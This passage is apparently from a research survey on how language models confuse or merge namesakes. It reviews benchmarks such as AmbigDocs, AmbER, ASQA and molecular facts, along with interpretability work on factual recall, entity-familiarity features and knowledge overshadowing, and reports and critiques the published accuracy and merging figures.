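Another approach still checks each fact separately, but first rewrites it to make clear whom it describes. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the example of a claim, taken from a text about a Swedish footballer, that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a document about another Ann Jansson could support the claim. Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" rules that out.

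Adding more detail, such as her date of birth and her club, makes the claim harder to verify, because a document has to confirm those as well and most documents about her won't. Gunjal and Durrett therefore define a molecular fact as a claim that identifies its subject when it stands alone and, among the wordings that do so, could be supported by the most documents.

To produce one, they ask GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether several people have the name. If so, as with Charles Osgood, the model picks a distinguishing feature such as profession or year of birth, and they use a second request to add that feature to the claim. For Julius Robert Oppenheimer, the model adds nothing. The method depends on what the model can recall about namesakes, so it is likely to miss an obscure one.

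Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 human-labelled claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. An automatic checker compared each claim with every namesake's page, and a verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
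| Atomic, unchanged | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

The simple prompt, which gives a model the whole biography and asks it to make the claim stand alone, did slightly better overall than the molecular method. The molecular method did better on unsupported claims, which include misplaced facts, but the checker still accepted about six in ten of them. Only about one claim in six was unsupported, so the overall accuracy mostly reflects the easier, supported claims. Rewriting the claims clearly helps, but on this evidence it doesn't replace grouping the facts by person.

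The argument for molecular facts over simple rewriting is that they are shorter. Gunjal and Durrett judged 25 claims by hand and found 52 per cent of the molecular versions suitably short and unambiguous, compared with 16 per cent of those from the simple prompt, which often included too much information. In a separate experiment on ChatGPT's answers to general questions, they found that rewriting added harmful extra material to between 1.7 and 9.6 per cent of claims, depending on the prompt. In one case, rewriting a claim that an album came out in 2018 added that it was a compilation. If a document gives the year but doesn't mention that the album is a compilation, the checker rejects the rewritten claim even though the date was right.

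Scores also vary with how the text is split into claims. Gunjal and Durrett cite earlier work in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the splitting method. A misplaced fact carries less weight in a longer list, so part of the difference between two published scores may come from how finely each team splits the text.

### What current evaluations count

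Recent papers have largely kept the original metric or something close to it. *It's All Training* (2026) asks models about 500 subjects from Wikipedia and has another model, DeepSeek-V3, check each fact against the subject's own article. One of its examples is Scipio Africanus, the Roman general who defeated Hannibal. His adoptive grandson, also called Scipio Africanus, destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. If a model credited the grandfather with that, the check should mark the claim as unsupported, but the score would not distinguish this error from an invented battle.

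The paper handles uncertainty more carefully than Chiang and Lee did. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole subjects, because facts about one subject tend to be right or wrong together. This matters especially for mergers, since a single confusion can make many facts wrong. Chiang and Lee's human scores cover about 2,100 facts per model from only 100 paragraphs, so a few badly merged paragraphs could shift the average.

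*TriQua* (2026) is closer to molecular facts. It breaks a text into claims, each with a subject, relation and object, and can attach qualifying details to them, such as the club a footballer played for. Its main test uses 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues collected, with evidence from the subjects' own Wikipedia articles. The subjects were not selected for having shared names, so a good result on this test is weak evidence of how well the method handles namesakes.

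In the biography experiment in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, a second model rates its confidence in each claim, assuming all the earlier ones are correct. This could catch a biography that merges two namesakes, since a man's death in 1970 should get a low rating once the text has identified him as someone who was alive in 2018. It would work only if the second model has enough information about both men to detect the conflict.

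None of these evaluations uses D-FActScore. *CORG* (2025), which deals with sets of documents about people and things that share a name, reports D-F1, a different metric that scores answers to questions.

Evaluations not derived from FActScore also tend to count namesake errors together with other errors. OpenAI's PersonQA is a set of questions about publicly known facts about people. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), OpenAI reported accuracy and a hallucination rate on PersonQA. A namesake's birthplace and an invented birthplace would both count as hallucinations, so these figures don't show how common either error was.

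*PolitNuggets* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find facts about little-known politicians, could fail to detect when a system merges two people. A judge model receives a politician's name and identifier, one fact, and snippets from several web pages, and rates the fact true, likely true, uncertain or false. It is instructed to choose "likely true" when the evidence is thin or ambiguous, and a snippet about another politician with the same name is ambiguous evidence.

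*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) instead starts from a list of facts already collected about each person and measures how many are consistent with the biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the biographies, which covered 524 computer scientists. This method would detect a biography that gave a scientist the wrong university, but it could miss a namesake's patent in a biography that got everything on the list right, because nothing on the list contradicts the patent.

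Two other benchmarks do not account for namesakes when they classify or score errors. *HalluVerse25* (2025) inserts errors into sentences from biographies and labels them by type, such as a wrong entity or a sentence that is false throughout. Its example of the second type is "John Doe invented the theory of relativity", although the statement is true of someone else. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions drawn from a database of about four million people and reports the share answered correctly. The database started from tables that combined each person's records partly by name. The team then matched these records to identifiers in Wikidata, a public database that gives every entity its own number. Any namesakes that this matching failed to separate would be merged in the answer key.

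Hu and colleagues do count the error separately, but for a knowledge base rather than biographies. Their evaluators judge whether two entries with the same name were rightly combined, and whether two that were kept apart, such as a pair both called "Brother Jack", are different. They make the same two judgements for entries with different names that might refer to one thing, such as "MBTA" and "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority". Scoring biographies this way could give separate figures for the share of facts that belong to a namesake and the share that belong to nobody. The annotators in Chiang and Lee's study already collected the information this requires by searching the other namesakes' pages for each fact that had failed.

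## Answering questions when a name fits several people, places or organizations

Researchers have also studied shared names by asking models short questions. A question about one fact leaves less room for mixing people up than a biography does, and researchers can list the correct answer for each namesake beforehand. For example, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" has more than one correct answer. Clay Matthews Jr. made 69.5 sacks (tackles on the quarterback in American football), and his son, Clay Matthews III, made 91.5.

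### Ambiguous questions before AmbigDocs

The Matthews question was a real Google search. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to find every plausible answer in Wikipedia to 14,042 such questions. More than half of the questions set aside for testing had several answers. Most of the ambiguity did not come from names. In a sample of 100 questions, 39 were unclear about which event they meant, such as a film's premiere or its general release, and 23 about which entity. A system had to give every answer, each with a reworded question that fits only that answer, so "69.5" had to come with a question that named Clay Matthews Jr.

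In 2020, Min and colleagues' best system usually gave too few answers. When a question had several, about half of the answers it gave were correct, but it found only a quarter of those it should have given. Min and colleagues also checked 50 of its outputs by hand. Of the 28 for questions with several answers, one was fully correct and 20 were partly correct, and 15 of those 20 contained a single answer.

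The wording of a question seldom shows that it is ambiguous. A program that saw only the question judged correctly whether it was ambiguous 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always guessing the more common label. Someone who has never heard of the elder Matthews would not notice that the question about sacks is ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) therefore separates questions that look incomplete, such as "Who won?", from those whose multiple readings are apparent only to someone who knows the subject. Most questions about namesakes are of the second kind.

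The search step can also confuse namesakes. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, built groups of questions called AmbER sets, short for Ambiguous Entity Retrieval. The questions in a group all use the same name, but each has enough detail to fit only one person or thing with that name. "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about a trombonist, yet one search program, BLINK, ranked the president's page first and the musician's sixth. The test needs questions about both men, because a program that always returned the president's page would pass if every question were about him.

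Chen and colleagues generated about 80,000 test items for 7,330 shared names and ran four search programs on them. On questions about people, the best program, Bootleg, ranked the right page first 77 per cent of the time for the namesake with the most Wikipedia views and 59 per cent for the others. The simplest program, which matches words, did so 28 and 7 per cent of the time. Bootleg got every question right for only 36 per cent of the names. The four programs ranked a namesake's page above the right one for 3 to 28 per cent of questions about the most-viewed person and 27 to 76 per cent of questions about the others.

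The questions were clear enough that seven people, asked to pick the right page out of three for about 120 of them, almost never chose wrongly. A question-answering model given the right page did about equally well on famous and obscure entities. On questions about things other than people, it scored 85 out of 100 for the most-viewed entity and 82 for the others. When it had to work from 20 pages picked by a search program, it scored 31 and 20. Chen and colleagues concluded that the search step causes the bias towards famous entities, and their figures support that. But the model given the right page read about only one entity at a time, so its scores don't show that it could tell two Abe Lincolns apart.

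Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022), in *ASQA*, used the AmbigQA questions but required a single paragraph that covers every reading and explains why there are several, which is closer to what chatbots now produce. Trained workers wrote such paragraphs, about 65 words long, for 6,316 questions. Stelmakh and colleagues scored a model's paragraph by having a second model answer each reworded question from it. The score, Disambig-F1, is the word overlap between those answers and the correct ones, averaged first over the readings of each question and then over all questions.

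| Source of the paragraph | Disambig-F1 |
|---|---|
| T5, an early Google language model, with no documents | 7.4 |
| T5 with five retrieved passages | 26.4 |
| People who did their own searching | 39.0 |
| T5 with the material that the human writers had | 59.2 |
| The human writers | 77.4 |

The five retrieved passages scored about 45 on their own, but T5 scored 26.4 after reading them, so it lost or garbled much of their content. One of the errors that Stelmakh and colleagues reproduce is a conflation. Asked "Who was the mother of dragons married to?", a question about Daenerys Targaryen in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, T5 wrote that the mother of dragons in that story is Liz Pennykettle, who makes clay dragons and sells them at pottery fairs. Pennykettle comes from a different series, *The Last Dragon Chronicles*, and the search step had supplied a passage about her. The two women have different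 names and share only the description.

Disambig-F1 doesn't show how often such mergers happen, because an omitted answer and a garbled one can lower it equally. ASQA also contains few questions about namesakes. Lee and colleagues found only 111 with supporting documents, so they built a larger set.

### Building questions from disambiguation pages

AmbigDocs starts with Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. For each surface name, Lee and colleagues collected the 100-word passages from the articles of all the entities it can refer to, about eleven passages per name. They wanted two passages about different entities that give the same sort of information, so that one question would have two answers. To find them, they measured the longest run of words that two passages share. They discarded pairs with a run of three words or fewer, which suggests unrelated topics, and pairs with a run of ten or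 more, which suggests nearly identical text. From the remaining pairs, they kept the one with the longest run. This gave 67,294 pairs, one per name.

GPT-4 then wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. One example in its instructions is about the age range for members of the Young Conservatives, which is 15 to 35 in the Czech Republic and 25 and under in Britain. Because GPT-4 was expensive, Lee and colleagues used it for only 1,500 questions, kept the 983 that passed their checks, and trained Llama2-13b to write the rest in the same way. They discarded a question, for example, if another model judged that a passage did not support its answer. Finally, Llama2-13b searched the passages about the remaining namesakes for further answers.

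The finished set has 36,098 questions and covers 102,624 entities, with an average of 2.92 correct answers per question. About half of the questions have exactly two. Lee and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand. Four had a wrong answer, and two had a passage about more than one of the namesakes. Some questions are a little artificial. "What is the primary use of Lake Whitney?" has one answer for a reservoir in Connecticut, another for a reservoir in Texas and a third for Lake Whitney Ranch, a youth camp. Few people asking about the use of a lake have a youth camp in mind, so a model that leaves the camp out arguably gives a better reply than one that includes it.

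### Five kinds of reply

Lee and colleagues classify each reply using three counts: the number of correct answers (*m*), the number of those that the reply gives with a fuller name for the entity (*p*), and the number that it gives without one (*u*). One of their test questions was "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?" Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from December 1929 to December 1930. Five models received a passage about each man.

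| Category | Rule | Reply to the Grundy question |
|---|---|---|
| Complete: every answer, each with a fuller name | *p* = *m* | GPT-4 gave both men's dates under their full names |
| Partial: some of the answers, each with a fuller name | *p* between 1 and *m* − 1, *u* = 0 | Mistral-7b gave Felix Grundy's dates under his full name |
| Ambiguous: one answer without a fuller name | *p* = 0, *u* = 1 | Llama2-13b and GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates but wrote only "Senator Grundy" |
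| No answer | *p* = 0, *u* = 0 | None |
| Merged: several answers, at least one without a fuller name | any other combination | Llama2-7b wrote that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838 |

Llama2-7b copied both sets of dates correctly and added only "and again", a false link like the "went on to" in the John Hemming biography. This merger is easy to spot because nobody serves Senate terms a century apart. If the two men had served in the 1920s and the 1930s, the reply would have read like an ordinary career with a gap.

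A program counts the answers by matching words. It first removes the surface name from the fuller name, so that only "Felix" identifies Felix Grundy and only "New Jersey" identifies the Hughesville in New Jersey. An answer counts towards *p* if at least one of its words and at least one identifying word appear anywhere in the reply. It counts towards *u* if the reply contains at least two of its words, or one if the answer is very short, but no identifying word.

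Matching words doesn't quite capture the definition of conflation used here. The rule would label the reply "two senators named Grundy served, one from 1829 to 1838 and the other from 1929 to 1930" as merged because neither first name appears, even though the reply keeps the men apart. It would also label a reply complete if it gave Felix the dates of Joseph and Joseph the dates of Felix. Lee and colleagues point out this weakness in a related score, and say that they saw no such swap in the 600 replies they read. On 500 replies that one of them had sorted by hand, the program's labels agreed with the human labels almost as well as two people's labels agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The rule is therefore good enough for comparing models, though any single label could be wrong.

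Lee and colleagues also score replies on a continuous scale, entity-answer recall. "Recall" here has its statistical meaning, the share of the expected material that turns up, and doesn't refer to a model recalling facts from training. If R stands for the share of a phrase's words that appear in the reply, then

entity-answer recall = (1 / *m*) × Σᵢ R(nameᵢ) × R(answerᵢ)

where the sum runs over the namesakes and each name again leaves out the surface name. Because the two shares are multiplied, an answer earns nothing unless the fuller name is there too. GPT-4's reply about the senators scores 1 and Mistral's scores 0.5. Llama2-13b, GPT-3.5 and Llama2-7b all score 0. The first two gave one man's dates accurately and the third combined two men, so a low score does not by itself show that a model merged anybody.

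### How often the models merged namesakes

In the main experiment, each model received up to five passages in random order, all containing a correct answer. The percentages below are calculated from the change from the original run and the results that Lee and colleagues report for a later variant.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | No answer | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 26.9 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 21.0 |
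| Mistral-7b | 32.8 | 41.9 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 18.9 |
| Llama2-13b | 12.9 | 33.7 | 22.7 | 7.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 18.9 | 6.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4 | 38.9 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 3.1 | 21.0 |

The share of complete replies ranges from 7 to 39 per cent, but the merged share stays within about four points of 20 per cent for every model. GPT-4 was by far the strongest of the five, yet it merged as often as Llama2-7b, one of the smallest. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-4 on only 500 questions, so its figure could be off by about four points either way. Either model size and general ability did little to prevent merging in this generation, or stronger models tried to cover more people and so had more chances to mix them up. The GPT-3.5 figures fit the second explanation to some extent. It mostly gave a single answer and merged nearly three times as often as it gave a complete reply, whereas GPT-4 gave almost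 two complete replies for every merged one. GPT-4 was therefore much more reliable when it tried to cover everybody, although a user asking one question has about the same chance of getting a merged reply from GPT-4 as from GPT-3.5.

These models invented little. In every setting, at least 84 per cent of the words in their replies came from the supplied passages. As in the Dick Hanley paragraph, most of the underlying facts were accurate.

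The merging rate of one reply in five applies when the passages cover every namesake that the question was built around, and real searches rarely find that many. When Lee and colleagues had a search program choose five passages for each question, an average of only 1.2 were among the correct ones. A model can't merge people whose passages it never receives, so the rate in a search product may well be lower. But the remaining passages may concern other people with the same name, as the AmbER results suggest, and the model could merge these too.

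### One document or several

Lee and colleagues also gave the models the same questions with one correct passage at a time. Every model did much worse with several passages than with one.

| Model | Answer recall, one passage | Answer recall, several | Entity-answer recall, one passage | Entity-answer recall, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Mistral-7b | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
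| Llama2-13b | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The five models had entity-answer recall between 0.76 and 0.84 with one passage (the main text of the paper gives the range as 0.70 to 0.80), but none reached 0.5 with several. All of them could find a fact in a 100-word passage, so an inability to extract facts from text does not explain their trouble with namesakes. Lee and colleagues take the drop to mean that models struggle to distinguish entities that share a name.

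That is part of the explanation, but the comparison overstates it because the two settings have different scoring rules. With one passage, a model got full credit for the name if it repeated "Senator Grundy" from the question, because there was nobody else to confuse him with. With two passages, it had to write "Felix". Answer recall ignores names, so it is a fairer basis for comparison. GPT-4's answer recall fell by 0.23, from 0.86 to 0.63, while its entity-answer recall fell by 0.35.

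Much of the remaining shortfall comes from a tendency to give only one answer. A model that never confused namesakes and always answered correctly, but for only one of them per question, would score 0.5 on a question with two correct answers and 0.33 on a question with three. Given the number of answers per question in AmbigDocs, it would average about 0.39 on both measures. GPT-3.5's answer recall with several passages was also 0.39. A model can therefore score below 0.5 without confusing anyone if it stops after the first answer.

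Of the replies not classed as complete, between 22 and 34 per cent merged different people, depending on the model. Nearly all the rest left somebody out or didn't say which person they were about. Omission was therefore more common than merging, as it had been for the AmbigQA system in 2020.

The instructions may have encouraged the models to leave out answers. They told the models to answer the question using only the context provided, without mentioning that the name might be shared or asking for every answer. Giving one senator's dates is a reasonable response to such instructions. Showing the models two worked examples raised the scores of four of the five, which suggests that part of the problem was unclear instructions about what kind of reply was wanted.

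Longer input is a weaker explanation, because five 100-word passages total only about 500 words, far less than any of these models could take in. When Lee and colleagues added retrieved passages to the correct ones until there were five, GPT-4's entity-answer recall fell from 0.47 to 0.36, while Llama2-7b's barely changed. But the extra passages came from a search for the question, so many of them probably concerned the same name or topic, and the drop may reflect confusion as much as length. A cleaner control, which the experiment lacked, would surround one correct passage with several about unrelated subjects.

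Models also seem to distinguish namesakes as they read, as with the two Georgias. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* measured this separation on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and Llama-2 7B, whose chat version merged namesakes in a fifth of its AmbigDocs replies, scored 0.87. If a model has already told the two senators apart before it starts writing, the error probably comes from how it uses that information while writing. However, the two studies used different texts, and an average of 0.87 doesn't show that the model had separated the two Grundys.

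### Newer models

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested three newer models on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. With an ordinary prompt that contained all the passages, Llama 3.3 70B gave every correct answer to 54.2 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o-mini to 51.5 per cent and Qwen2.5 72B to 41.2 per cent. Without the passages, no model exceeded 4.3 per cent, and Wang and colleagues observe that a model answering from training alone tends to give just one valid answer. They also introduce RAMDocs, a harder set of questions, and MADAM-RAG, a method in which several copies of a model debate the documents.

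These figures are higher than GPT-4's 38.9 per cent of complete replies in 2024, but the two measures differ. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained all the right answers and no wrong ones, even if it didn't say which answer belonged to whom. Llama2-7b's merged reply about Senator Grundy would pass because it contains both sets of dates. On this measure, GPT-4's complete and merged replies from 2024 could both have counted as correct, which would put it as high as 60 per cent, above all three newer models. The 2025 scores therefore can't show whether merging has become less common. Running the five-category program on a current model's replies would answer that without new data.

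*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results for a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on a related task. Each question involves a right entity and a similar wrong one, such as the physicists Klaus von Klitzing and Rudolf Mössbauer, and a detail like the place of study determines which one is meant. GPT-5.2 answered 92.8 per cent of the questions about athletes correctly, 90.4 per cent of those about musicians and 82.6 per cent of those about buildings. About one in nine answers were wrong overall, which shows that a recent model still sometimes picks a similar entity instead of the right one. The model had to choose between two candidates with different names rather than write about both, so these errors are not mergers.

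The lower score for buildings suggests that results about people may not carry over to places and organizations. AmbigDocs includes many places, such as lakes, temples and railway stations, but Lee and colleagues don't report merging separately for each kind of entity. In the AmbER sets, only about 0.2 per cent of the questions about things other than people concern cities and 0.7 per cent concern businesses, while 45 per cent concern films.

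AmbigQA, ASQA, AmbER and AmbigDocs are also all in English. The rate of merging could well differ in other languages, because how often names coincide depends on the language and the script. For example, many Chinese names written with different characters have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, so two people whose names are distinct in Chinese may have identical names in English text.

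## How a name calls up facts stored inside a model

The models in the AmbigDocs experiments could read a passage about each senator. A model answering closed-book has no passages, so any fact it gives about a namesake has to come from its weights. Researchers in interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, have a fairly detailed account of how a name calls up stored facts when it belongs to one well-known thing. Explanations of what happens with a shared name are mostly inferred from that account.

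### From the words of a name to a fact

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each one. In each layer, an attention component copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward component works on one token at a time and resembles a lookup table. If the token's vector matches a pattern learned in training, the component adds further information to it.

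Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, retrieves a fact. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They scrambled the vectors for the name so that the model lost the answer, then restored the original values one location at a time to see which brought it back. The feed-forward components in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, mattered most. Over about 1,000 facts, restoring one of them raised the average probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. They then edited the weights of a single layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this kind of tracing doesn't predict which layer is best to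 edit, so the edit is weaker evidence of where the fact is stored than it seems.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described the steps of factual recall in order by blocking attention between chosen tokens and checking when the model lost the answer. For example, the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" should continue with "Apple".

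1. In the early layers, the model combines the tokens of the name into one representation at the last of them, "Music". The feed-forward components add many attributes of the company to it, whether or not the question asks for them.
2. Information about the relation, "is owned by", travels to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token draws the matching attribute, "Apple", out of the representation of the name.

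When a user asks for a biography of Dick Hanley without supplying documents, the tokens of the name are the same whichever man the user means, so the early layers can add both men's attributes (Olympic swimming, Michigan, football, Northwestern) to one representation. None of the three steps records which man an attribute belongs to. If the biography has already mentioned an Olympic medal when the model reaches "died in", the medal should make the swimmer's facts more likely, but the model merges the two men when the name influences the prediction more than the medal does.

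These models process text from left to right, so context that comes before a name can also influence which attributes the model gathers at the name. In "the swimmer Dick Hanley", the word "swimmer" can have this effect at "Hanley". In "Dick Hanley, the swimmer", the description comes after the name, so the model has to sort the namesakes' attributes at later tokens. The order may make little difference in practice, since later tokens can draw on both the name and the description.

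This account extrapolates from experiments that weren't about namesakes. Geva and colleagues used only prompts that their models completed correctly, which would tend to exclude names for which a model gives a namesake's facts instead.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models*, the study with the two Georgias, comes closer to the problem because it also tests whether separation between representations helps the model choose between entities. In a task where guessing would be right half the time, representations from early layers gave the right entity about 74 per cent of the time, and layer 4 did best. Entities with better-separated representations also tended to score higher. But one of the examples is San Diego and San Francisco, whose names only partly overlap, and the study tests how well mentions can be told apart, not which stored facts a model retrieves when it is given a name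 shared by two entities and no context.

### Signals that a name is familiar

A model also needs some way of determining whether to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?*, using Google's Gemma 2 models and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's vectors into many features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable kind of input. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown, based on whether the model could recall facts about them. They found some features that were active for known names across all four categories, and others that were active for unknown names across all four.

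These features track knowledge and also affect behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a known-entity feature, the chat version of the model made up answers about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Strengthening an unknown-entity feature made it refuse questions about famous people.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for the familiar name suppress the group, and the model answers "basketball". Nothing suppresses it for Michael Batkin, an invented name, so the model declines to answer. The researchers could make the model name a sport for Batkin by manipulating the features.

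The same paper describes a case where this goes wrong without any manipulation. When asked to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy or say it didn't know one, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the error to Karpathy's name being familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although the model couldn't recall a paper of his. It then produced a famous paper from the same field.

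This can fail when people share a name. Suppose a user asks about an accountant called Michael Jordan whom the training text never mentions. If the familiarity signal responds to the name, the basketball player's fame suppresses the refusal the model should have given. The model might then describe the basketball player, who is the wrong referent. If the request mentions accountancy, the model might instead merge the two people by giving the accountant the player's birth date and home town. A name with no famous bearer, such as Michael Batkin, would be safer.

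Neither study tested that situation, so we don't know how much of a request affects the signal. A model might learn that "Michael Jordan, accountant" is unfamiliar even though "Michael Jordan" is not. Lindsey and colleagues say that their technique gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and both studies used models that their makers have since replaced.

### When frequent facts displace rarer ones

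Familiarity determines whether the model answers, and how often the training text repeated each fact influences which answer it gives. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It describes what happens when a question contains several conditions and the one that training made dominant makes the model neglect another. In one of their later examples, a model asked about a famous singer in North Korea answers Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" and "famous" outweigh "singer".

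The errors appeared even when the training text contained only true statements, so removing false statements wouldn't prevent them. Zhang and colleagues varied how much more often one condition appeared than its rival in the training data. The error rate grew with that imbalance. It also grew with the length of the dominant condition's description, since a longer description leaves the rarer condition with a smaller share of the question.

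In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formula. If R is the error rate and P is the ratio between the popularity of the dominant fact and that of the rarer one, then

R ≈ a + b × log P

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Going from a ratio of 2 to 1 to a ratio of 4 to 1 therefore adds as much error as going from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1. Most of the damage comes early, and a namesake doesn't have to be world-famous to interfere. The same kind of relation held for the length of the shared text relative to the words that distinguish the two facts, and for model size, where larger models made more of these errors.

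Two people who share a name are close to an extreme case of this. A request that contains only the name has no words to tell them apart, and in "Dick Hanley the swimmer" the word "swimmer" has to outweigh everything the model learned to associate with the name. The comparison is only an analogy, because Zhang and colleagues tested competing conditions in a question, not shared personal names. Popularity also seems to matter less when the model is given documents, since Chiang and Lee's models picked the most-viewed namesake only about half the time.

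A rarer fact can remain in the weights even when a more common one overshadows it. Zhang and colleagues devised a way of choosing words that boosts whatever the dominant condition is suppressing, without further training. They report factual accuracy gains of 27.9 per cent on their own test and 13.1 and 18.3 per cent on two others. Changing how a model picks words can't add facts to its weights, so in the cases the method fixed, the model must already have held enough information to give the right answer.

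### Invented people who never share a name

It is hard to study how a name calls up stored facts using ordinary training text, because nobody knows exactly how often the text mentions each person named Dick Hanley. Researchers who want to control the training data therefore invent people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could complete the biographies but mostly failed to answer questions about the people. When each biography appeared in several wordings, the models linked the facts to the person's name and could answer the questions.

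*How do language models learn facts?*, the 2025 study with the invented population, tracked this process during training. Its models first learned general patterns, such as what sort of thing an employer is, and then stopped improving for a while. During that plateau they formed the attention circuits that recall depends on, and afterwards they learned facts about individuals. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others. As the models began to learn these facts, they also began to give confident answers about people they had never encountered.

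Both studies gave every person a unique full name, so a main experimental method for studying recall leaves out the conditions under which models merge namesakes. The results on frequency don't fill this gap, because no two people in these populations share a name. An experiment could give some pairs of people the same name and vary how often each person's biography appears. This would show how large the imbalance must be before one person's facts displace the other's, and whether mentioning an employer is enough to separate them.

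### Asking for a name together with a description

The strongest evidence that a current model can keep namesakes apart comes from GPTKB 2.0, the knowledge base that Hu and colleagues extracted from GPT-5.1 in 2026. They started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, though any entity with enough connections would probably have worked, and asked the model for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object. Each object that was itself an entity became the subject of a new request, and so on.

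It is hard to tell when two objects with the same label are different things. For example, the model might produce the triple "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich", which refers to the film, when the knowledge base already contains Munich the city.

1. The program finds the five existing entities whose labels are most similar. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, sees the triple along with the label and description of each candidate, and picks one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". An actor's notable work is unlikely to be the capital of Bavaria, so it should pick "none of the above".
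2. GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description of the new entity from the triple, in this case a 2005 film.
3. GPT-5-mini compares the description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same label. This catches matches missed earlier for very common labels, such as "Terminal 1", which 113 entities share.
4. If the film is still new, it gets its own identifier, and the description goes into later requests for facts about it.

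Hu and colleagues checked the results by hand, with 100 cases of each kind.

| Decision | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same label, treated as one entity | 98 |
| Same label, kept apart | 100 |
| Different labels, treated as one entity | 91 |
| Different labels, kept apart | 95 |

One of the two wrong merges in the first row involved Eleonora Gonzaga. GPT-5.1 had produced a triple stating that Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a sixteenth-century Duke of Urbino, was influenced by a woman of that name, who was his mother and lived from 1493 to 1550. The program instead linked her to an entity described as the Eleonora Gonzaga who became Holy Roman Empress by marrying Ferdinand II in 1622. To use the duke's family connection, the linking model would have had to recall when he lived and who his mother was. The two women are much harder to tell apart than a city and a film, because they had the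 same name, came from the same family and both married rulers.

As far as the example shows, GPT-5.1 recalled the right name for the duke, and the error occurred when GPT-5-mini attached that name to the wrong woman. A reader of the resulting triple would conclude that an empress influenced a man who had died before she was born. Nothing in the example shows GPT-5.1 mixing up the lives of the two women.

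The 98 per cent is an average over easy and hard cases. Many same-label merges involve names with one obvious bearer, such as the constellation Taurus in the paper's example of a correct merge. If only ten of the 100 sampled cases involved a label shared by several entities, two errors would mean that one in five of those merges was wrong. Hu and colleagues don't report how many did. With only 100 cases, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93 per cent to almost 100.

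The perfect score for keeping entities apart does not rule out wrong merges. The sample consisted of pairs that the program had already separated, so the check could find one entity wrongly split in two but not two people wrongly merged into one. Without its third step, the program merged five of 100 entities that it should have added as new into existing ones. Hu and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the full program.

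Correct linking also does not guarantee correct recall. To show that GPT-5.1 holds separate records for namesakes, we would want to know how often the facts it lists for one belong to another. A human judge found 94.5 per cent of a sample of 200 triples from the whole knowledge base true and 2 per cent false. This is encouraging, but only about one entity in twelve shares its label, so the sample probably contained few triples about namesakes.

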